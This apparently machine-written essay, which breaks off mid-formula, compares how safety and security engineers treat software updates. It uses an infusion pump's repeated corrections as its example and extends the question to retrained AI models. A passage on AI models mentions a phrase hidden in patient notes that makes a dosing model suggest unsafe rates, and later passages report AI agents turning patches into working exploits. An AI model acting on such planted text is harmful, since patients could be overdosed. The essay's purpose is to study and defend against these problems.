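# Safety and security engineering as guides to managing updatable AI systems

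## What safety and security engineers mean by a change

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from causing accidental harm, and security engineering aims to protect them against deliberate attack. The two fields developed separately. In *AI Safety and Security*, McDermid (2025) dates safety engineering to the 1950s and security engineering to the 1960s, and finds them still poorly integrated, although engineers have long known that an attacker can cause an accident. Safety and security engineers also give opposite advice about software updates. A safety engineer who has evidence that a version of a system is acceptably safe wants to leave that version alone. A security engineer expects people to keep finding new ways into the system, and wants to change it each time they do. The same conflict arises with AI models, which developers often retrain and replace.

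In April 2016, the engineer Peter Bernard Ladkin wrote on a mailing list for system safety practitioners that the requirements for updating safety-critical software conflict with the usual security update cycle, and that "nobody - nobody - I have talked to knows how to solve that problem". He complained that recent guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, glossed over the conflict. Peter Bishop (2016), in *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, replied the next morning that he had met the same conflict in the systems he had looked at. Bishop, also an engineer, was chief scientist at Adelard, a London firm that assesses safety-critical systems. He wrote that for safety you leave an approved system alone unless you really have to change it, but for security "you have to update all the time" because new attacks and vulnerabilities keep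 turning up.

Robert Barnes of Rolls-Royce objected to treating safety and security as separate subjects. A system can be reliable and insecure, he argued, but it cannot be safe and insecure. Bishop agreed, and said that his point was about time. Engineers could assess the safety of an older system against a fairly predictable set of threats, approve it and leave it alone unless they had good reason to change it. A system open to attack keeps changing, so for as long as it runs, somebody has to show that security updates have not disturbed its safety functions and keep revising the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If Barnes is right, the conflict between security updates and safety is, if anything, worse, because refusing an update is no longer the safe choice.

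Steve Tockey (2016), in the same thread, thought developers were partly to blame for the problem. In his experience, most security updates fix holes left by poor coding, and few respond to a new kind of attack. He argued that better development would make most of them unnecessary. He offered no figures, and even on his account some updates would remain. Better development also comes too late for a hospital that already owns a badly written device. If a weakness is found after the device has been approved, the approved device has to be changed, whoever was to blame.

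### The vocabulary, on one hospital pump

An infusion pump delivers fluids and drugs into a patient at a programmed rate. The Ivenix large volume pump, made by Fresenius Kabi, is a useful running example. It exchanges data with a management server on the hospital's network, and Fresenius Kabi has had to correct the pump's software several times since 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published notices of the corrections.

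Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns what the system may do to its environment, and security concerns what the environment may do to the system. A pump that gives too much sedative is a safety failure, and an intruder reaching the pump through the network is a security failure. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, distinguish the two by cause, with safety covering accidental failures and security covering malicious attacks. An intruder changing a dose is therefore a matter for both disciplines under the first definition, but only for security under the second. *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a guide for hospitals, says that both safety and security staff should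 give such risks special attention.

A **hazard** is a set of circumstances that could lead to harm. FDA's *Update on Alert*, which concerns letters of January 2025, describes one involving an infusion pump. If a nurse started a secondary infusion at the exact moment the primary one finished, the pump later returned to the primary and kept delivering it at the old rate until someone stopped it or the bag ran dry. This could happen without an attacker or a broken part. Fresenius Kabi had reported no injuries, but FDA listed oversedation and unsuccessful resuscitation among the possible results.

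**Vulnerability.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The pump also had a vulnerability that might have let an intruder access its resources, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* of 2024.

A **patch** is a small software update that repairs a known flaw, usually a security flaw, but a release can include other changes too. Version 5.9.2 of the pump's software closed the vulnerability and also corrected five ordinary faults, including an unresponsive screen. A hospital that wanted the security repair had to install the other changes with it.

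A **baseline** is a recorded, approved version of a system against which engineers compare every later change. NIST's definition of *baseline configuration* adds that people may alter it only through change control, the procedure for proposing, assessing, authorising, testing, releasing and recording changes. The pump's baseline must include the version of the management server's software as well as the pump's own, because version 5.10.2 of the pump's software required hospitals to install version 5.2.2 of the server's software first.

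**Assurance** is justified confidence in a system, and also the work of producing that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend setting out the case for confidence as claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. For the pump, one claim might be that it never delivers more than the programmed dose. The evidence would have to include tests in which two infusions run at the same time.

**Certification** is an authority's formal decision that a product meets its requirements. Authorities differ in what they examine. Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, criticised the FDA for letting medical devices onto the market after reviewing documents, without testing how the devices function or how easily staff can use them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American aviation regulator certifies only airplanes, engines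 and propellers. It accepts software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

Safety and security engineers understand the word "change" differently. For a safety engineer, a change is any departure from the baseline, however small. Menon and Vidalis give the example of an allow list, the list of things a system will accept. Security staff update such lists routinely, but safety principles require an impact analysis first, to study which functions and evidence the new entry could affect, and then a revision of the safety case. For a patch, engineers must also revalidate the effect of the new code as rigorously as the system's importance to safety demands. Security engineers regard installing patches as part of running the system, and find a lack of change suspicious. Menon and Vidalis apply this even to the tools engineers use to build a system. Safety practice keeps those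 tools as constant as possible during development, so an attacker who knows this has the length of the project to exploit them.

The pump's own record gives some support to both instincts.

| Maker's letter | Remedy | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Version 5.9.2 | Five software faults and one vulnerability |
| January 2025 | Version 5.10 | Over-infusion when two infusions coincide; pump fails if staff pause the alarm sound 70 times or more |
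| November 2025 | Version 5.10.2 | Wrong battery readings; screen freezes on some rates typed with two leading zeros |
| April 2026 | Keep the pump plugged in until a further update | False battery-health reading leads to shutdown |

The last two rows are related. Before version 5.10.2, a pump on battery power could shut down without the usual sequence of warnings. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* of February 2026 reports two serious injuries associated with the faults this version was meant to repair. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* says that version 5.10.2 itself "introduced an anomaly" in which the pump could report a false battery health, typically 69%, and sound an alarm that shut it down within five minutes unless someone plugged it in. (The earlier notice had told hospitals to replace batteries at 70% or below, so a false reading of 69% fell within the range for replacement.)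 Engineers call this a regression, something that worked before an update and fails after it. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall LVP software of the Ivenix Infusion System (IIS)* (2026) attributes the fault to software design and lists 32 affected systems. Fresenius Kabi had reported no serious injuries from it by the end of April.

A hospital choosing between versions 5.10.1 and 5.10.2 had no harmless option, even though the update was made for safety reasons and no attacker made it urgent. We can't infer from one product how often updates go wrong.

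### How networks brought the two kinds of software together

For decades few engineers had to face this choice, because the software that needed constant patching and the software that could hurt people ran on different machines. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, described the two in *When safety and security become one*, a 2017 post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. He wrote that engineers knew how to make two kinds of fairly secure system. The software in a phone or laptop is complex and exposed to online attack, so its maker patches it regularly and typically abandons it after a few years, because maintaining too many versions costs too much. The software in safety-critical machinery had tended to be simple, stable, thoroughly tested and kept off the internet.

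Frequent patching works only for products with short lives, and leaving software alone works only for machines that attackers cannot reach. A connected car lasts a long time and attackers can reach it, so neither approach suits it. Anderson asked how a programmer writing navigation code for a 2020 Land Rover would ship patches for it in 2050, given that the industry already struggled to keep software patched for three years. He rejected scrapping cars sooner because of the carbon emitted in making them. Making a car emits about as much carbon as its lifetime of fuel, so cutting average mileage from 200,000 to 70,000 would treble the industry's emissions.

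The post introduced the study by Leverett and colleagues, which the European Commission had funded to find out what happens to safety regulation once everything contains a computer. They looked at road transport, medical devices and electricity, and asked whether approval of a car or a medical device would one day depend on regular software updates. They saw benefits in updates. A regular cycle shortens the exposure window, the time attackers have to exploit a flaw on an unpatched system, and sending a safety repair online costs far less than recalling the product.

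A reader of the blog who signed as MattS explained well why updates make certification difficult. Certifying a system as safe means showing that it does what is needed and nothing else. The possibility of malware undermines the claim that it does nothing else. A patch that keeps the malware out restores that claim, but it also changes the system, which puts in doubt whether the system still does what is needed.

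Hospital pumps, like cars, went from standalone to connected. O'Brien and colleagues describe how they once interacted only with the patient and the staff. Hospitals then connected them to medication systems and electronic health records for good clinical reasons, but this gave intruders a route to the pump's settings, including the drug library that holds its dosing limits. Pumps stay in service for a long time, so the supplier of a pump's operating system may stop supporting it before the hospital retires the pump. The hospital may also be unable to add its own antivirus software, because the pump is a validated medical device with a set configuration.

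In 2015, FDA warned hospitals that an unauthorised user could reach another pump, Hospira's Symbiq, through a hospital network and change the dose. Leverett and colleagues write that FDA ordered hospitals to stop using it. But the American Hospital Association (2015) reported at the time that FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to move to other pumps as soon as possible, and knew of no case in which anyone had broken into a Symbiq in a health care setting.

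A network connection can also cause harm without an intruder. One of the Ivenix faults of August 2024 could make a pump stop working altogether if it repeatedly failed to get a network address from the server. Menon and Vidalis note that safety engineers had often assumed that isolation kept their systems free from interference. After the first reported cyber-attack on an industrial safety system, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) concluded in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* that networked technology makes existing safety analysis inadequate.

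### Versions of an AI model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, a large set of numbers that no programmer writes by hand. A training algorithm produces the weights by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model does better on examples or tasks. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights again.

Suppose the pump's management server ran a model that suggested infusion rates. Its developer would usually train the model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy that same copy. Freezing provides a baseline, because the hospital receives exactly the weights that the evaluators tested. Suppose the model then suggests rates that are too high for small children, or someone discovers a phrase that makes it do so when included in a patient's notes. The first is a safety problem and the second a security problem, but the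 developer may well address both by fine-tuning the model, which produces a new set of weights to evaluate.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who come to AI from work on aircraft and other critical systems, see two difficulties in this. First, engineers lack strong knowledge of how a learned model works in any particular instance, so they struggle to show that it meets its specification, which aviation has learned to do slowly and reliably. Second, they see "the fox guarding the henhouse" when developers correct a model only by adjusting the model itself.

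They also warn that AI researchers often use "safety" as an umbrella term for many kinds of harm, including misuse by malicious people. Engineers use the word more narrowly and distinguish accidents from attacks. Without that distinction, the disagreement over updates is hard to state.

Developers can change a model in use in two ways. Most often they replace it with a new version on a known date, and the weights stay fixed between releases. With continual learning, the model keeps updating its weights from new data while it is in use. If the pump's model learned from each day's infusions, the model used to suggest a dose on Friday would have different weights from the one evaluators tested on Monday, even though nobody had released a new version.

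## Why safety evidence belongs to one fixed version

Safety engineers have a good argument for leaving an approved system alone. Tests and analyses concern one configuration of the system, and a small change can have effects far from where the programmer made it. So the old evidence counts for the changed system only where someone shows that it still applies. Records of recalls and faulty repairs give this argument some support. An unchanged system can still become unsafe, though, because the world around it can change.

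### What the evidence is about

*CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), the 61508 Association's guide to checking safety software, has assessors look for test results that identify the exact software revision, the exact hardware revision and the test environment. A pass is evidence only about that combination of software, hardware and environment.

The assessed configuration can include much more than program code. For a service built on a large language model, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes the weights, the operator's standing instructions to the model, the settings for how it picks words, the document search system, and the filters, stored answers and routing rules around it. An operator who edits the standing instructions has changed the assessed configuration, even though the weights are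 the same.

Analyses depend on the version at least as much as tests do. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses aircraft to explain why engineers need analysis. A catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which would take roughly 115,000 years to show by testing alone. Engineers therefore rely mainly on a near-complete understanding of the design, including its hazards and what prevents each one. If an engineer shows that a pump's alarm code cannot delay its dosing code, that result covers only the version of the code they analysed.

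The effects of a software change are hard to predict. According to FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a change that looks small and local can cause serious problems elsewhere in the program. Even short programs follow different paths for different inputs, and a defect on a rarely used path can stay hidden until long after release.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tell a story about the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. When the computer starts, the kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared and uses whatever is there to seed its random-number generator. After someone wrote code to fill that memory with zeros, the generator and some important kernel functions stopped working effectively. The new code did what its author intended, so it would have passed a test run on it alone.

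### The rules for changing safety software

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for safety systems that contain electronics and software. It grades safety functions by how reliable they must be, from safety integrity level 1 to level 4. Part 3 covers software, and the 61508 Association's guide sets out what assessors expect when a company modifies software it has already released.

The company needs a written modification procedure before anyone changes the code. Someone then files a request that describes the change, the reason for it and the hazards it might affect, and work begins only after an authorised person has approved the request. Engineers carry out an impact analysis to find which software parts and documents the change affects and which tests they must run. If the change affects safety, they return to the appropriate phase of the software's life cycle. They might return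 only to the coding phase to correct a mistyped number, but for a new dose limit they would return to the safety requirements and work through everything that follows from them. They then reverify the changed and affected modules, run regression tests (repeats of tests that the software passed before) and revalidate the complete system, with the scope depending on the integrity level. The company records all of this and links it to the original request.

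Most of the procedure depends on the impact analysis. If the analyst misses a dependency like the one in the Linux story, the engineers may follow every later step correctly and still test the wrong modules.

The infusion pump falls outside this standard. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* notes that IEC 61508 does not cover medical systems or commercial aviation. But the FDA asks device makers for much the same thing. After any change, even a small one, the maker has to re-establish that the software is valid by analysing how far the change affects the whole system, then running enough regression tests to show that the parts nobody meant to change still work.

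French railway law has a "globally at least equivalent" rule, under which a changed system must be at least as safe as it was before the change (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*). The rule prescribes a result rather than the work engineers do after a change, which is what IEC 61508 prescribes. This is closer to what passengers care about, but someone still has to show that the new system is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues found that practitioners in several industries use this idea informally, but that nobody seemed to have worked out what it implies for the evidence.

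In aviation, frequent software changes make impact analysis a burden. Chuck Wolber, a Boeing engineer, developed a version of Linux, certified under the aviation software standard DO-178B/C, that Boeing delivers on most of its aircraft. In *Building for Safety in a Security and Feature Focused World*, he lists the difficulty of assessing the impact of changes among the problems of such work, and paraphrases a remark that the Linux kernel gets nine patches an hour. That is more than 200 a day, and Boeing would need to analyze the impact of each one to keep up.

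### 46,000 tests and one changed line

Suppose an infusion pump has a cut-off that must stop the flow whenever a dose reaches its limit. The maker wants to show that the cut-off fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the occasions that call for it, which engineers call demands. Testers simulate demands like those in hospitals and see no failures. If the true probability of failure were exactly 1 in 10,000, the cut-off would pass one test with probability 0.9999, and *n* independent tests with probability 0.9999ⁿ. The testers want a run so long that a cut-off this bad would have at most a 1% chance of getting through it:

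0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,050

Engineers say that a pass shows the claim with 99% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood give the same number of tests, rounded to 46,000. Their tables imply that the number of failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence is 4.6 divided by the failure probability to be ruled out, and for 95% confidence it is 3 divided by that probability.

The calculation holds only under strict conditions. What one test leaves in the software's memory must not affect the next test. The testers must notice every failure, and the probability of failure must stay constant. The mix of inputs in the tests must also match the mix in future use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match be exact.

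Suppose a programmer then changes one line of code, altering how the screen reads typed numbers. This example is based on the Ivenix pump, some versions of which froze when staff typed certain rates with two leading zeros. The change has no obvious connection with the cut-off.

A strict regulator would discard all 46,050 tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection system in which the regulator took this position. The power company had offered to show that the system failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 failure-free tests. If a test failed, the company would have to repair the fault, and the regulator would then count only the failure-free tests run since the last repair.

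Even restarting the test count from zero after a repair can require too few tests. Littlewood and Wright point out that an early failure is evidence against the software, and perhaps against the people who wrote it, and that repairing one fault doesn't remove that evidence. By their calculation, if the system fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version should pass 5,635 further tests, about a thousand more than the original requirement. If it fails at the end of the first run, 2,033 further tests are enough. They admit that their calculation leaves out the possibility that the repair makes the system worse, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make it.

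The opposite policy is to keep all 46,050 tests because the engineers are nearly sure that the new line is harmless. Littlewood and colleagues worked out what "nearly sure" is worth. Let *p* be the old version's failure probability, and suppose that the engineers know it exactly. Let *c* be their confidence that the new version is no worse. Before anyone tests the new version, its expected failure probability could be as high as

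1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *c* at 99%, the answer is about 1 in 100, a hundred times worse than before. Nearly all of that comes from the remaining 1% of doubt, because the worst case is a new version that fails every time. That assumption is extreme, and one test would expose such a version, but subtler damage is much harder to rule out. A version that failed on 1 demand in 1,000, ten times the limit, would still pass 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time.

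Assessors can also count old tests for less than new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, complain that engineers usually either reuse old evidence whole or discard it. In their worked example, a self-driving car stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous for the car. On their assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 summer ones. We can't apply that ratio to the pump's 46,050 tests, because the benefit of old evidence levels off as it accumulates. The paper also leaves software updates to future work. Still, the example suggests that evidence from before a change can lose most of its value even when the assessor has good reason to think the change adds no danger.

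How many of the pump's test results remain valid depends on how well the engineers can show that the screen code cannot disturb the cut-off, and the length of the change is a poor guide to how many will.

The maker could also rerun the tests. If a simulator can run one test a second, 46,050 tests take less than 13 hours, which is short enough to repeat for every release. If each test needs ten minutes of real pumping, they take about 320 days on one pump. The case for leaving software unchanged is therefore much weaker for systems that can be tested in fast, realistic simulations.

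No simulator can supply a billion hours of realistic flight, so aircraft makers need another approach. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a gradual one. If careful analysis has already made engineers 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous faults, a period of failure-free testing supports a prediction of safe operation for about ten times as long. A new aircraft type might need 100,000 safe hours in its first year, when few planes are flying, so 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough. The first year's safe flying then supports a prediction for the second year, and so on. But if the maker changes the software in the third year, engineers have to show that the first two years still count as evidence for the new version.

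### How often changes do harm

The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect when changing the software after first releasing it.

Later changes caused about four times as many software recalls as everything else combined. We can't work out from this how likely a change is to lead to a recall, because FDA doesn't report how many changes makers made in those years. It also doesn't count the faults that changes removed, or the patients who would have been harmed without them. The recalls are also about thirty years old. FDA observed that software may improve with age as people find and remove hidden defects, and it asked makers to control changes more tightly, not to stop making them.

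Studies of repairs come closer to measuring how often a change introduces a defect. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post for software developers, quotes an estimate by the software analyst Capers Jones that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. In very complex and badly structured programs, the share has exceeded 20%. The risk grows when a release contains several repairs. Version 5.9.2 of the Ivenix pump's software corrected five faults and one vulnerability. If Jones's average applied to each repair independently, a release like that would have about a 35% chance of containing at least one new defect. The defect might be trivial, but the hospital wouldn't know that when it installed the release.

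Experienced developers make such mistakes too. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied incorrect repairs in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system that had been evolving for 12 years. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues examined cases in which repairing one regression introduced another, whose repair could introduce a third. The pump's case was similar, since repairing its battery problem introduced a new battery fault.

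All this supports the claims that changes need checking and that even a repair is a risk. It gives much less support to refusing changes, because none of these sources compares systems that received a repair with systems that did not.

### Modular code

Engineers can limit an impact analysis to the changed module if programmers have divided the software into modules with few connections between them and documented those connections. The FDA accepts that careful documentation of this kind can reduce the work of validating a change, provided the maker has kept the original test cases and results. If the maker has thrown them away, a small change may cost far more to validate.

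Statistical evidence can also be modular. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020) derives a limit on the failure probability of a whole system from failure-free tests of its components. With such evidence, a maker who changed only the screen module might be able to keep the cut-off's test record and repeat only the screen's tests.

Ladkin and Littlewood explain that under IEC 61508, if engineers can't adequately separate a safety function from the rest of the software, the rest has to meet the same integrity level. Bloomfield and Rushby count the mechanisms that keep components separate among the hardest engineering problems in computer science. A maker who wants to skip re-testing after a change therefore needs good evidence, before making the change, that the separation works.

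### Changing surroundings

Evidence can also stop applying when nobody has changed the software. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, discuss cases where a company wants to use a product with a service record in a different environment, such as an ordinary commercial component in a safety system. The code may be identical, but its service record comes from the earlier environment.

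Ladkin and Littlewood describe critical software with a maintenance mode, which is switched on by a particular combination of inputs and in which the software routinely fails to do its normal job. The supplier's service record will probably contain no examples of this, because the supplier doesn't regard maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment sometimes produces that combination, the software will sometimes fail, however many thousands of failure-free hours its record shows. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

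These examples explain why Ladkin and Littlewood demand an identical mix of inputs. Taken literally, this would rule out most operating experience, since next year's patients are never quite the same as last year's. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a company that wants to run safety software on a real-time operating system with a long failure-free record, and say they can't see how the company could show that future inputs will match past ones. In practice, engineers have to judge which differences matter, much as they do in an impact analysis, but without a change request to trigger the work.

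Some systems work in surroundings that change so much that a fixed version cannot stay safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes "open worlds", such as public roads, where a system will meet things that did not exist when its developers trained it. When a new kind of vehicle appears, developers need to collect examples, retrain the part of the system that recognises vehicles, and adjust how the car responds. The report describes this cycle as a requirement for working in such places and calls for developers to document every change as part of the safety assessment. Attackers are a harder problem than new vehicles because they deliberately look for inputs that the system handles badly.

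## Why security needs frequent updates, and what waiting costs

Software can become less secure without anyone changing it, because its security depends partly on what attackers know. A flaw in a pump's network code may go unnoticed for ten years. Once somebody finds it, the pump is easier to attack, even though the code is the same. Even 46,050 failure-free tests of the pump's cut-off give little protection against this, because an attacker who finds one sequence of inputs that defeats the cut-off can send it every time.

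People keep finding flaws in old code, and AI has sped this up. In spring 2026 Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to scan thousands of open-source projects, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The news site Techzine reported 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Security firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they checked. Repairs came more slowly. Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so some of the unpatched flaws may have been disclosed too recently to be fixed.

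Once a patch is out, attackers can find the flaw it fixes by comparing the new version with the old one, even without the source code. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested whether AI agents could build working attacks from compiled programs. On 20 of the tasks, the Codex agent succeeded twice with the old version alone and five times when it also had the patched one. These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The agents' records show that the patch sometimes pointed straight to the flaw, and sometimes led the agent to drop an unpromising flaw and look for another. Standard protections that developers can switch on when they compile a program stopped most of these attacks. Of 20 tasks that Codex had completed without the protections, it completed only 2 with them on.

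Open-source projects can reveal a flaw even earlier, because their developers often put a fix in the public code before users receive it. According to *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011), attackers could tell security fixes from ordinary changes by following links to bug reports. Even if developers disguised the descriptions of their changes, attackers could still find the fixes by using off-the-shelf machine learning on details such as who wrote each change.

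An attack that works on one copy of a program will usually work on every other copy of the same version. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before a patch existed, and three more did so after Microsoft released patches in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Random hardware faults don't spread this way, since a worn battery in one hospital pump doesn't make other pumps more likely to fail.

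### The exposure window

A system's exposure window opens when an attacker can first exploit a flaw in it, and closes when the owner installs a patch or otherwise removes the flaw. Researchers can rarely observe the opening, so they work from recorded dates. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) uses five: when someone reserves an entry for the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, when the entry appears, when someone first observes an attack, when the maker releases an update, and when the owner installs it. The owner controls only the time between the update's release and its installation.

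Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates how long after a patch's release attackers begin to exploit the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates an average of −7 days for 2025, so exploitation began a week before the patch came out.

A hospital can't use this average to work out how long it has to install a particular patch. The average can fall below zero because attackers exploited some flaws long before anyone patched them, even if they exploited others only weeks after the patch. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. A patch that arrives after the first attack is still worth installing because more attackers may follow, as they did with SharePoint.

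Kutscher did not see AI as the direct cause of breaches in 2025, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. By autumn 2026 attackers were using AI agents widely. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, Patrick Miller describes a November 30 alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools. Miller also cites a Reuters survey of 16 firms that deal with breaches, most of which had seen October cases rise by between 30% and 100%. But CISA concluded that the tools change the speed and scale of attacks and leave the tactics much the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre listed exposed passwords, missing authentication and badly configured systems among the weaknesses that attackers were using. Patches do little about most of these, so not all of the rise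 in attacks is an argument for faster patching.

### CISA's three-day deadline

On June 10, 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with the most dangerous vulnerabilities within three days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and possible exploitation of the vulnerability. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" over systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk (Satter, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, 2026).

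An agency sets each patching deadline by answering four questions. Can the public reach the system over the internet? Does CISA's catalogue list the vulnerability as already exploited? Could an attacker automate every step? Would a successful attack give partial or total control of the system? According to CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, the possible deadlines are 3, 14 and 60 days, or the system's next major upgrade. In the worst cases the agency must also check whether an intruder has already got in, because a patch rarely removes one (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*).

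The order binds civilian agencies of the federal executive branch but exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the order does not apply to contractors either, although agencies must review their contracts. Agencies have until about December 7, 2026, to meet the deadlines in every case, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, makes matching rules mandatory by the same date. A private hospital or power company has no such duty, though CISA encourages such organisations to follow the same approach.

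Instead of patching within the three days, agencies may sometimes disable the software or take it off the internet. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026), a security vendor's guide, notes that isolating or uninstalling the affected system also counts. An agency that needs two weeks to test a patch can therefore isolate the system while it tests. This is harder for a hospital whose pumps receive their drug libraries over the network, because isolation may remove a safety feature as well as the attacker's access.

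CISA also accepts part of the safety engineer's case for leaving systems alone. It lets agencies put off low-risk repairs, in some cases until a system's next rebuild, so that staff can concentrate on the few urgent ones. But Denis Calderone, the chief technology officer of a security firm, asked Mascellino who would make sure that agencies carry out real risk assessments, given the cuts to CISA's budget and workforce.

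### Fixes that take months to arrive

Hospitals and utilities often can't patch in three days because nobody has released a patch for their equipment yet. The equipment maker uses software components that other developers maintain. After those developers fix a component and release the new version, the equipment maker has to build it into the product and repeat the product's safety tests. The hospital or utility then has to find a time to take the equipment out of service, and sometimes has to wait for an engineer to visit.

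In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, a post on the RSA Conference's blog, Agarwal measured the first part of this delay in two cases from 2026. AI-assisted review found nine flaws in two open-source components, each within a week, and the maintainers began fixing the code within a day of receiving the reports.

- **Medical imaging.** Five flaws affected DCMTK, software that many imaging systems contain. One let an outsider read patients' scheduling records. Corrections began to appear in the public code on May 12, seven weeks before an official warning explained them. The maintainers never issued a numbered release with the corrections, so the warning could only direct users to a snapshot of the source code.
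- **Electricity substations.** Four flaws affected libIEC61850, which handles control and protection messages inside substations. The worst allowed an attacker to run code on a test system without logging in. Corrections began to appear on May 8, and the release and the warning both followed on July 23, 76 days later.

Two cases can't establish a typical delay, and neither warning reported an attack. The 76 days also cover only the time until the component's release. Agarwal calls this the first leg, because equipment makers could not begin formal patch testing without a supported release. Throughout those 76 days, an attacker could read the corrections, but a utility had not been told that they mattered.

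Agarwal gives an example of how attackers can use such a head start. In February 2025 the software company Ivanti shipped what looked like a routine release. Mandiant judged that a group linked to China had probably studied the release. The group was attacking Ivanti's customers by mid-March, weeks before Ivanti published a warning.

Phones have a similar problem, although their makers can update them over the air. *Aftershock* (2026) describes an automated system that turned bugs in the Linux kernel into 17 working attacks on Android phones. An attacker with all 17 could have kept access to Google's Pixel 9 throughout the period studied, from August 2024 to October 2026, and to the Pixel 10 from its launch in August 2025, because at least one attack worked at any given time.

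Writing patches faster would not shorten these delays much. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled the race between patching and attack, and found that even eliminating the time needed to write patches would only slightly reduce the share of systems open to attack. Installing patches sooner reduced it more. Agarwal suggests warning users as soon as a fix becomes public, and having hospitals require suppliers to list their products' components. Neither step removes the safety testing, which Agarwal accepts is there for good reasons.

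### Choosing a date

An owner who already has a patch may still have reason to wait. Some patches are faulty, and the faults gradually come to light as other people install them. Waiting therefore lowers the risk of installing a bad patch but raises the risk of an attack.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this into a model for system administrators. They advised installing a patch on the first day *t* when

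*p*<sub>fail</sub>(*t*) × *e*<sub>recover</sub> + *e*<sub>patch</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>breach</sub>(*t*) × *e*<sub>breach</sub>

The left side contains the chance that the patch will cause a failure, the cost of recovering from that failure, and the cost of installing the patch. The right side contains the chance that leaving the system unpatched will lead to a breach and the cost of recovering from that breach.

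To estimate the first probability, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Software makers had issued patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18%. Half of the faults were discovered within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500 days. The researchers found no comparable data on breaches, which depend heavily on the site. They suggested patching after 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of faults seemed to slow down at those points, but warned that with so few cases the pattern might be due to chance.

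Their figures are enough for a small example. Suppose that a new patch has an 18% chance of being bad, and that this chance halves every 17.5 days if nobody reports a problem. Suppose also that a bad patch and a breach cost the same, that installing the patch costs nothing, and that an unpatched system has a fixed daily chance *h* of a breach. If the owner installs the patch on day *t*, the total risk is roughly

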